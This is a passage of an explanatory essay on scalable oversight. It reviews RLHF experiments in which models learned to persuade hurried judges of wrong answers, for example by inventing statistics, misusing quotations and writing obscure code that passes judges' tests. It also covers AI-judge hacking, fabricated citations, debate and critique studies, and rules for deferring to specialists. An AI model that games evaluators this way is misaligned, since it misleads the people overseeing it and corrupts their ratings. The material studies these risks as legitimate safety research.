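The paper's abstract gives the rise in wrongful acceptances as 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points; in relative terms, judges accepted wrong answers about 60% more often on both tasks. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that both versions of the model had got wrong. With the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

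The judges might simply have become readier to approve everything. In that case, they would also have wrongly rejected fewer correct answers. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, the change in wrongful rejections, as a share of all answers, is

(change in error rate − change in approval) / 2.

This gives a rise of 4.8 points with the task-specific reward, a fall of 1.0 with the general one and almost no change on APPS. The judges accepted many more wrong answers without a matching drop in wrongful rejections, so they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

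The judges didn't put in less effort after RLHF, either. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY before and after. On APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of judges on QuALITY with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward, and 90% on APPS. With only ten programmers, the APPS result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

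### Why the wrong answers convinced people

Before RLHF, the model's mistakes were often easy to spot. It might argue for one option and end up defending the other, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After RLHF, its wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In an answer about academic publishing, it made up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. It also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, which could mislead even a judge who checked the quotation.

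After training, the model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, whereas those from the earlier version typically failed the first. They also had fewer of the common mistakes that judges looked for, and their tangled structure made the logic harder to follow, so judges had to rely more on their tests. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the supplied ones. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the supplied tests, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

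To test whether the reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge the models' answers to 160 of the questions. More answers were correct, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed rewards. On QuALITY, judges often chose "unsure", because this training had rewarded only the right choice, not a convincing argument.

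The team also tried to detect wrong programs without human judges, using a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The classifier scored 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, where guessing would score 50%. On the RLHF model it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the RLHF model had not recognized its own errors, so its internal activity showed no sign of them.

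### The missing passages

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment and began by repeating the QuALITY training with the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But the trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others.

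The code suggested why. During training, the model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether the passage supported it. The model being trained usually had to guess, and it could earn more reward mainly by arguing more convincingly for its guess.

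Readers of the original paper could hardly have known this. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model in training, which was given the beginning of the passage. The paper discusses neither omission.

Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the problem on APPS. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. They suggest the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read.

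They then corrected the QuALITY training that used the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. In the original experiment, accuracy had ended at about 50%, no better than guessing between two options.

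Chandna and colleagues then removed the passages again while keeping the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the older model or its instructions must also have contributed to the original fall in accuracy. Chandna and colleagues reasonably conclude that the original result is fragile, but they go too far in attributing the fall entirely to the missing text.

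Their test for the effect is also narrow, because it requires accuracy to fall. It would not count a model whose arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed near chance. Yet Wen and colleagues reported much the same pattern, in which approval rose with no real gain in correctness.

### The original team's reply

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were intentional. They had withheld the passage from the reward model because people in a hurry can't check a long text, and because judges in earlier experiments hadn't had the whole passage either. They added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still do it. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, such as software that verified quotations.

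The reward model is only loosely comparable to hurried people. The experiment's own judges had the passage and could check at least some of it in three minutes. A reward model without the passage is more like a rater outside her field, who can follow the ibuprofen answer but has nothing to check it against. The original training may therefore imitate fairly well what happens when raters can't check the facts at all, but it is a poor match for the paper's stated subject, the "standard RLHF pipeline", in which developers would normally give both models the text a question is about.

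The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Its evidence is strongest for QuALITY with the general reward, the only training Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran. The task-specific reward had the same missing passages, so its results are also in doubt. The APPS results are less affected, because a program that passes two easy tests and fails the other 32 earns the full reward even if the model saw the whole problem. Chandna and colleagues repeated none of the human judging.

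They also call it "clearly true" in theory that training for human approval rewards misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial products. Those cases involved feedback from users, which they distinguish from paid annotators' ratings. They consider the risk plausible for future models, but think the original experiment greatly overstated its size.

### Later tests with AI judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found a similar pattern without missing passages, though with AI models as the judges. Wang trained small models on school mathematics problems, and the judge saw each problem and solution but no answer key. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 69% to 90%, while the model's accuracy went from 61% to 59%. The same model's accuracy rose by about five points when Wang rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones.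 An even smaller model showed no clear gain with either reward, so it provides weaker evidence about the judges. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start generally accepted fewer wrong answers by the end.

Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models against their own verdicts on similar problems. Their pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%, though Zhou had suppressed the models' reasoning, which probably kept accuracy low. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the models' errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a deliberately weakened AI judge became unreliable more easily during training.

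These results make it more likely that training against a judge who can't reliably spot errors produces persuasive errors, even when the judge has the whole question. But small AI models may fall for different mistakes than people do.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for a related effect in released models. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in models before the training that turns them into assistants and 56.7% in models after it. Naboulsi concludes that the reward may have caused the difference, but that the models may also just be following requests for sources. Proving that the reward is the cause would take an experiment that changes it during training. One such experiment could repeat the QuALITY experiment with complete passages, compare a reward based on human ratings with one based on true correctness, and have people judge the answers.

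### How accurate the hurried judges were

The bugs affect the explanation of why the model changed, but not the record of what the judges decided. Even before the model went through RLHF, the judges accepted 41 to 47% of its wrong QuALITY answers and 30% of its wrong programs. At 250 words a minute, reading an average passage would take about 15 minutes, five times as long as the judges had. More time would probably have helped, since people without a time limit had determined the right answers. But no group judged the same arguments without a limit, so Wen and colleagues' experiment can't show how many of the errors were due to haste. It also didn't compare judges with different levels of skill, so it can't show how generalists would have done.

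The same judges were right 69% of the time on the first set of programs but only 54% of the time on programs from the retrained model. A company would therefore need to test its raters again whenever it changes the model.

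## Non-expert judges given AI critiques and debates

The judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had to find a model's mistakes on their own. A second model could help by pointing out possible flaws or arguing for the opposite answer. But the second model can also be wrong, and the judges who most need its help are the least able to notice its mistakes. To test whether this helps, researchers need questions that the judges can't answer reliably but someone else can.

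### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to run such tests, which she called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Researchers pick a task, such as giving medical advice, on which a model could do better than most people but worse than specialists. Generalists supervise the model, without consulting the specialists or their writings, until they feel sure of its answers. The specialists then score those answers. A method of supervision that keeps passing this test might also work on questions that no specialist can check.

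Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first test in a simplified form. They used existing answer keys instead of specialists, and their participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One group answered exam questions, many of which required specialized knowledge. The other answered questions about QuALITY stories, with five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. With the model's help, accuracy rose from 57% to 75% on the exam questions and from 49% to 77% on the stories. The model alone scored 66% and 67% at best.

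Each group had only five people, and the researchers left out the best unaided performer in each because that person already outscored the model. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which let participants learn when to trust the model. Someone overseeing a more capable model would not get that feedback.

*Confirmation bias* reanalyzed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model about an exam question were less likely to get it right. They may have answered what they knew and copied the model on the rest. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, but it doesn't catch the model's errors on questions where the person knows nothing. People probably also chatted longer about harder questions, which could explain part of the pattern.

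### What a critique gives the judge

A critique is more focused than an open chat. One model answers the question, and a second model, or another copy of the first, lists possible flaws in the answer, ideally identifying the sentence and the problem with it. The judge checks each point, dismisses those that are wrong, and gives her verdict. This lets her spend her few minutes on the doubtful claims instead of checking every sentence.

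Critics also report flaws that aren't there. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 answers are flawed, and that a critic finds the flaw in 240 of them but wrongly reports one in 140 of the 700 sound answers. A judge who believes every critique will be right 80% of the time, as often as the critic. To do better, she must recognize some of the false reports or notice flaws the critic missed, and either may require knowledge she lacks.

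OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### A debate about a story the judge has not read

In a *debate*, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that a debater would find it easier to expose a lie than to maintain one. Unlike a single critique, a debate gives the judge a reply to each objection.

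*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on science fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. In each of three rounds, the debaters simultaneously wrote up to 150 words each, having read any earlier rounds. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word.

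In an invented example, two debaters disagree about why a captain turns her ship around before reaching a colony. One argues that she is short of fuel, and the other that she has learned of a disease there.

1. The fuel debater quotes a line about a needle in the red. The disease debater quotes the captain telling her engineer that they have fuel for both legs of the trip. The software verifies both quotations.
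2. The disease debater quotes the sentence before the one about the needle, which shows that the needle belongs to the oxygen gauge. The fuel debater replies that the captain was lying to her engineer, but offers no quotation.
3. The disease debater quotes a radio message about a fever in the colony. The fuel debater repeats the line about the needle.

The judge would probably choose the disease, and with good reason. At 250 words a minute, a typical story would take her about 20 minutes to read, but she can read a 900-word debate in under four. In that time she can check whether a quotation supports the claim made for it and whether a debater has left an objection unanswered, but she can't check anything that neither debater quoted. If a later scene reveals that the radio message was a hoax and the captain really was out of fuel, she will get the answer wrong unless the fuel debater finds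 that scene. Khan and colleagues read through the judges' mistakes and found that the most common cause was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations.

The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with only the question and the answers. In a third condition, which researchers call *consultancy*, the judges could question a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. They were right 78% of the time in this condition. In earlier research, people who had read the stories scored 89% on a similar set of questions.

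Khan and colleagues don't report a time limit. Their judges spent over a thousand hours on about 6,500 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each. The researchers had trained 30 people and kept the best 21 as judges. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy.

The team also made the arguments more persuasive, using AI models as judges. The judges became more accurate when they read debates and less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. The debate result is encouraging for anyone who worries that rewarding approval produces convincing errors, because both sides became more convincing but the side with the right answer gained more.

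Khan and colleagues acknowledge that these debates relied on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could make up a story in which its answer was correct. A quotation from a medical guideline could prove to the ibuprofen rater what the guideline says, but she might still not know whether it applies to this patient.

### Debates about COVID-19 and unfamiliar science

Two later studies used claims about the real world instead of stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The AI debaters had relevant sources and cited them, and each session took about 11 minutes. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it. When participants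 heard from a single adviser, which was right about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The abstract reports a 15.2% improvement for people with mainstream views, which is the gap between their final scores with debate and with the single adviser. Debate itself raised their accuracy by about seven points, the same as for the skeptics.

The single adviser's results depended heavily on whether it was right.

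| Final accuracy with a single adviser | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right at first | 90% | 49% |
| Judge wrong at first | 75% | 19% |

A wrong adviser talked about half of the people who had started with the right answer out of it. But AI advisers in real use are usually right much more than half the time. Over all the sessions, people ended up correct in 84% of cases when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If an adviser were right in a share p of cases and people responded to it in the same way, their accuracy would be

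0.84p + 0.37(1 − p).

At p = 0.7 this comes to 70%, the same as after a debate. At p = 0.9 it is 79%, though someone who copied the adviser would score 90%. So debate beats a single adviser in this experiment only if the adviser is wrong more than about 30% of the time. Debate could still be the safer choice when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or when its developer has trained it to be persuasive.

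*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covers ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant answered one question with two options, read a debate of up to 600 words, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

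The gain looks large partly because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. A group that starts with an unlucky run of wrong answers tends to improve on a second try, even if people guess again. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance. Debate probably helped these readers, but a final score of 57.6% is far too low to rely on.

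Combining opinions improved accuracy more. Carro and colleagues took votes among small groups who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident members, and the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Individuals who were very sure of their answer after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of participants were that sure.

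Debate may also help less as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research on four oversight games. For a given gap in ability, the weaker overseer succeeded more often with debate than with the other games, but it failed more often in every game as the gap grew.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied a task closer to what contract raters do. They asked people recruited online to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web and gave a verdict was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes among several people were right 80.6% of the time.

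The AI also reported its confidence in each verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people and an AI together do better than either alone, the result is called *complementarity*. The team chose the 62% cutoff using results on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.

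The researchers then tested which parts of the AI's work helped raters on the 280 hard sentences, showing different parts to separate groups. Raters did best when they saw the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. This raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy improved when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did not detectably fall when it was wrong.

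When the AI was right, raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were the most accurate group, at about 85%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, and the gain and loss roughly canceled out. This is *over-reliance*, trusting help more than it deserves. On-screen warnings that the AI could be mistaken did not prevent it. A one-round debate, in which the AI made a full case for each verdict, caused no detectable over-reliance but didn't help either.

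The combined system reached 91.3% with the evidence on screen and several raters per sentence. Unaided raters took less than two and a half minutes per sentence in the first round. Raters worked more slowly in later rounds, but the sentences were also harder, so we can't tell from these times whether the help made them faster or slower.

The benefit disappeared in a third round, when the same pool of raters had more practice. Unaided individuals now scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. The practiced raters had less to gain from the AI, but it could still mislead them.

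### Help that passes on the AI's errors

In *Confirmation bias*, participants again scored lower than the AI. The 192 participants each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, spending about seven minutes per question. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they chatted with it, but the model alone scored 75%. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them trust its answer less, and they did better on questions it got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

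Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people added little to GPT-5-mini's accuracy even on 191 questions chosen because the model had low confidence. The questions came from sets that included GPQA, where unaided people averaged 38% on the hardest questions. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

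A second kind of help split each question into parts and asked people to answer the parts where the model's confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 25 points on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, but these figures come from about 30 and 15 questions. Accuracy didn't rise on conversations in which someone might be lying. Xu and colleagues think the parts covered the conversation's topic but not whether anyone was being deceptive.

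*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including cultural knowledge, lies told by AI models and plans that might be unsafe for an AI agent to carry out. Some raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with reasons. Others worked through a task that Google's Gemini had split into parts and partly filled in. The table compares the majority verdicts of three raters with the same model's separate answer to each item. The figures for items the AI got right are derived from the study's other results.

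| Share judged correctly | AI wrong | AI right | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help (items split by Sonnet's answers) | 37% | 76% | 62.5% |
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | 21% | 84% | 61.7% |
| No help (items split by Gemini's answers) | 36% | 78% | 62.5% |
| Tasks split up by Gemini | 22% | 89% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Those corrections matter most, because a company that already has the AI's answers needs people mainly for the cases it gets wrong. On 12.7% of all items, the raters were right without help and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have scored 78%, compared with Sonnet's 65.3%. The selection methods Shi and colleagues tried produced no gain on average.

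Raters with the three candidates accepted 18.8% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 10.3% without help. They also accepted more of the safe plans, which is consistent with the help making them less cautious rather than teaching them anything about danger.

On a set of questions about AI lies, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than chance. They can't simply have deferred to Sonnet's ranking, since the candidates appeared in random order without it. The wrong answer may have come with the most convincing reasons, or the wrong answers that models rank highly may also seem plausible to people.

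Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between groups don't prove that the help caused the differences. The differences also varied widely by task. Accuracy fell 26 points on one set of factual questions, probably partly because the assistants couldn't search the web. On a set about bias and fairness, it rose by more than 30 points with both kinds of help.

### Planted errors in EduPanel's scores

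Unlike these studies, Dong, Lin and Lee's *EduPanel* (2026) included planted errors of a known size in the AI's advice. The AI system, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos without help, then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had altered some of its scores by at least two points. The analysis used 26 of these planted errors.

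The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the scores that were about right. These rates give a signal detection d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, meaning the experts could somewhat tell good scores from bad but tended to accept both. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

The test was also easy in one respect, because Dong and colleagues discarded any planted error that required knowledge from outside the video to find. One error in the original material did require such knowledge. A biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. EduPanel detected the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, including one who wrote that they didn't know enough to judge it. The experts specialized in teaching, and at least some of them were not specialists in biology.

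The experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw EduPanel's scores, in cases where the researchers hadn't altered those scores. No comparison group scored the videos twice without help, so some of the improvement may come from practice. One researcher had also set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against the experts' own unaided consensus.

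Few people changed their scores. Participants revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was about right. Committing to a score first probably protected them from bad advice, but it also limited how much they could learn from good advice.

### Time saved or knowledge replaced?

The best evidence that help saves time comes from the story debates. People who read a four-minute transcript were almost as accurate as those who had read the whole text, at least when the debaters found the right passages. Bowman and colleagues' participants used their model in a similar way, asking it for a quotation and then searching the story for it. In both experiments, any reader could understand the evidence once somebody had found it.

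AI help makes up for missing knowledge less reliably. People did much better on law, medicine and exam questions with a model than without one, but mostly by adopting its answers. They still couldn't check those answers, so the help was useful only when the model was right. Showing people evidence without a verdict comes closest to letting them check for themselves, and in one study it worked on facts that a web page could confirm. The raters in that study did not have to judge whether a proof was correct or a treatment suited a patient.

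More time alone doesn't seem to fix over-reliance. Shi and colleagues found that people often spent much longer on a task without becoming more accurate. But the researchers didn't assign people different amounts of time, so the harder items may have taken longer.

None of these experiments varied both time and knowledge. Bowman and colleagues came closest, with one task in which people lacked time and another in which they lacked knowledge, but the tasks used different people and different questions. An experiment could have cardiologists and lawyers judge the same medical answers, with and without a critique, in four or forty minutes. If critiques mainly save time, they should help the cardiologists who have four minutes but hardly help those who have forty. If critiques replace knowledge, they should still help lawyers who have forty minutes, including on answers where the critic is wrong.

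## How to decide who judges which case

Even if a company knew exactly how well lawyers and cardiologists judge medical answers, with and without a critique, it would still have to decide who should judge the next one. It has four options. A generalist can decide alone, a generalist can decide with help such as search results, a specialist can decide, or the company can accept an AI judge's verdict.

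### The deferral rule

Each option has an expected cost:

expected cost = chance of a wrong verdict × harm of a wrong verdict + cost of time and delay.

The company should pick the cheapest. For a choice between a generalist and a specialist, that means deferring to the specialist when

(generalist's error rate − specialist's error rate) × harm of an error > extra cost of the specialist's time and the delay.

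In the invented example below, a generalist's rating costs $1, or $2 with help. A specialist's rating costs $30, plus $5 for the delay. An AI judge's rating costs a few cents, which the table omits. Each cell gives the chance of a wrong verdict and the expected cost.

| Item to judge | Harm of an error | Generalist | Generalist with help | Specialist | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of an email | $20 | 10%, **$3** | 10%, $4 | 8%, $37 | 20%, $4 |
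| Date that a web page can confirm | $100 | 30%, $31 | 8%, **$10** | 5%, $40 | 12%, $12 |
| Drug interaction | $1,000 | 40%, $401 | 25%, $252 | 4%, **$75** | 12%, $120 |
| Long physics calculation | $300 | 50%, $151 | 45%, $137 | 15%, $80 | 4%, **$12** |

Sending the drug interaction to a specialist instead of a generalist with help lowers the error rate by 21 points. That saves $210 in expected harm and costs $33 more. For the email, the specialist's two-point advantage over the generalist saves 40 cents.

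The $1,000 estimate of the harm from a bad medical answer can't be exact, but the company often doesn't need a precise figure. The specialist is the best choice for the drug interaction whenever an error does more than about $440 of harm. If wrongful acceptances do more harm than wrongful rejections, the company can multiply the chance of each error by the harm it does and add the results.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler rule for an AI system that can either act or ask a person. They assume the person is always right, so the system should ask whenever its own chance of being right falls below

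1 − (cost of the person's time / harm of an error).

If an error does harm worth four times a specialist's fee, and the specialist is always right, a system should refer any case it is less than 75% likely to get right. If the specialist is right only 90% of the time, that threshold falls to 65%. Referring a case the system is 70% likely to get right would then raise the chance of a correct judgment by 20 percentage points, and the harm avoided would be worth, on average, only 80% of the fee.

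### When specialist time runs out

The rule may send specialists more items than they can handle. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that a judge with limited capacity should take the items on which her advantage over the alternative judge is largest, which are not necessarily the hardest. If a generalist and a specialist are right 50% and 55% of the time on a hard question, but 75% and 95% of the time on an easier one, the specialist should take the easier one. A judge who is less accurate overall can still be the better choice for some items. In one comparison of two older language models, the model with 32% accuracy overall did better on college chemistry than the one with 47%.

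Wu and colleagues measure capacity by the number of items reviewed. But some specialist reviews take longer than others, so a company should rank items by how much harm each minute of review prevents. Suppose a team of cardiologists has 720 minutes a day for the following work.

| Invented example | Items a day | Minutes each | Harm prevented per item | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
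| Treatment plans | 20 | 60 | $240 | $4.00 |
| Drug interactions | 40 | 12 | $210 | $17.50 |
| Dosage checks | 60 | 4 | $60 | $15.00 |

If the cardiologists start with the items where they prevent the most harm, they will spend the day on 12 treatment plans and prevent $2,880 of harm. If they rank items by harm prevented per minute, they will finish all the drug interactions and dosage checks and prevent $12,000. Any further time would go to treatment plans, so an extra hour is worth $240. Economists call this the *shadow price* of the cardiologists' time. If another cardiologist costs $150 an hour, the company should hire one.

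Each item sent to a specialist can make later ones wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the expected cost of that delay to the cost of deferring an item to the specialist. Suppose each waiting item costs $2 an hour and the specialist needs two hours per item on average. An item that joins an empty queue then costs $4 in delay, and one that joins behind nine others costs $40. The same item could therefore be worth sending to a specialist when the queue is short but not when it is long. In a simulation with medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference while the experts kept up, but it made a large difference once they fell behind.

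In content moderation, delay also does more harm with some posts than with others. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats this harm as proportional to a post's views, which are hard to predict. Because of that uncertainty, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) separates three decisions: how to classify a post for now, whether to send it to a person, and which waiting post that person should see first.

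### Signals that an item needs someone else

To apply any of these rules, a company has to predict which items a generalist will get wrong. The easiest way is to let raters skip an item or report low confidence. Google's contractors lost the right to skip most unfamiliar topics in December 2024. Raters who are allowed to skip do so only when they notice a problem. A Moroccan moderator who takes the harmless Yemeni word *zamel* for a slur sees no reason to pass the post on, and the management editors who judged research pitches were hardly more accurate when they felt confident. This method therefore misses errors by raters who don't realize they lack the knowledge to judge an item, and those errors may be the most important ones to catch.

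A slow response might reveal doubts that a rater doesn't report. But *ResponseRank* (2025) found that response time was not a useful sign of how strongly raters preferred one answer to another in the MultiPref dataset. This may be because the raters also had to spend time categorizing and justifying their choices.

Software can also sort items by topic or language before anyone reads them, as Meta's dialect routing does. This doesn't depend on raters knowing their own limits, but it misses specialist questions that look ordinary. If a user asks for breakfast ideas and mentions that she takes a statin, the reviewer needs to know that grapefruit interacts with some statins, but a topic classifier might well label the question as cooking. It would also send cardiologists many questions about the heart that any careful rater could handle.

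A company can give each item to several raters and send it to a specialist when they disagree. This works well if the raters make independent mistakes. If each of three raters has a 30% chance of approving a wrong answer, all three will approve it only about 3% of the time. But if each has an 85% chance of approving it because it is tidy, all three will approve it 61% of the time, and it won't reach a specialist. Raters also disagree about questions of taste, which a specialist can't settle.

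An AI judge's uncertainty can also help decide which cases to send to people. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system gained 1.6 points of accuracy when people took over judging the sentences the AI was least confident about. A developer can ask a model for its confidence, or have it answer the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Neither method catches an error that the model makes confidently every time.

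DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight models' confidence matched their accuracy at predicting human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or whether readers would call a comment toxic. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it referred cases to a person. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some comments.

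The models also differed in how much certainty they required before acting. Some referred half their cases to a person when their accuracy was about 54%, while others did so when it was above 90%. After training on worked examples, one small model followed the cost rule almost perfectly when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it produced an unfounded estimate and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. These models are no longer current, but a company would need to measure how well any model it uses estimates its own accuracy and how much certainty it requires before acting.

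### Checking items that nobody flagged

The ibuprofen answer could go unflagged by all of these signals if the raters were confident and agreed with one another, and the AI judge was equally confident. To find such errors, specialists must also check a random sample of unflagged items. If 10% of the unflagged medical answers are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. The company can then look for what the errors have in common and adjust its routing.

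Software that learns when to defer needs this kind of check too. In the system that Saketos and colleagues study, the software gets feedback on an AI's answer only if it sends the answer to an expert. After a few lucky correct answers, it might start to accept every similar answer, and then nobody would discover the later mistakes. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. With 50,000 queries in total, their formula gives an assumed accuracy of about 1% after three correct answers out of three, and 88% after a hundred out of a hundred.

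This caution reduces the risk of being misled by lucky early results, but not by later changes. Once the algorithm has classed a type of answer as reliable, it may stop sending such answers to experts and miss a drop in quality. Raters' accuracy can also fall when a model changes, as happened with the programmers Wen and colleagues tested. Random checks therefore have to continue for as long as the system runs.

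### Learning to defer

Older research on *rejection learning* trained models to decline a case when they were unsure, with a fixed penalty for each one they declined. In *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), the fixed penalty gives way to the errors of the person who takes the case. The model's training then minimizes the errors of the whole system:

- if the model decides, its own error counts;
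- if it defers, the person's error counts.

Madras and colleagues call this *learning to defer*. Their example is a model that is bad at recognizing melanomas without pigment. With a fixed penalty for deferring, it would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

The researchers tested the method on data about criminal defendants and medical patients, using simulated decision-makers instead of people. Each decision-maker had information that the model lacked. In one test, the researchers made the decision-maker unreliable by reversing 30% of its verdicts on younger defendants or male patients. The model learned to defer to it less often on that group and more often on the other. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone, even though the decision-maker was less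 accurate overall than the model.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how to train one network to do both jobs. If errors are equally costly and the expert's time is free, the ideal rule is to defer when

chance that the expert is right ≥ chance that the model's best answer is right.

Their network sorts images into ten categories and has eleven outputs, one for each category and one for "defer". During training, it is rewarded for choosing the correct category and, if the expert labeled that image correctly, also for choosing "defer". It gradually learns which kinds of images the expert tends to label correctly.

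In a test with small photographs, crowd workers, who were right about 95.2% of the time, served as the expert. The network decided 52% of the images itself and got 99.2% of those right. Overall accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for a method that estimated the network's and the expert's confidence separately. The workers were therefore right on about 93% of the images they received, somewhat below their usual rate. A manager who saw only that number might wrongly conclude that the workers had become careless, when they were getting harder images.

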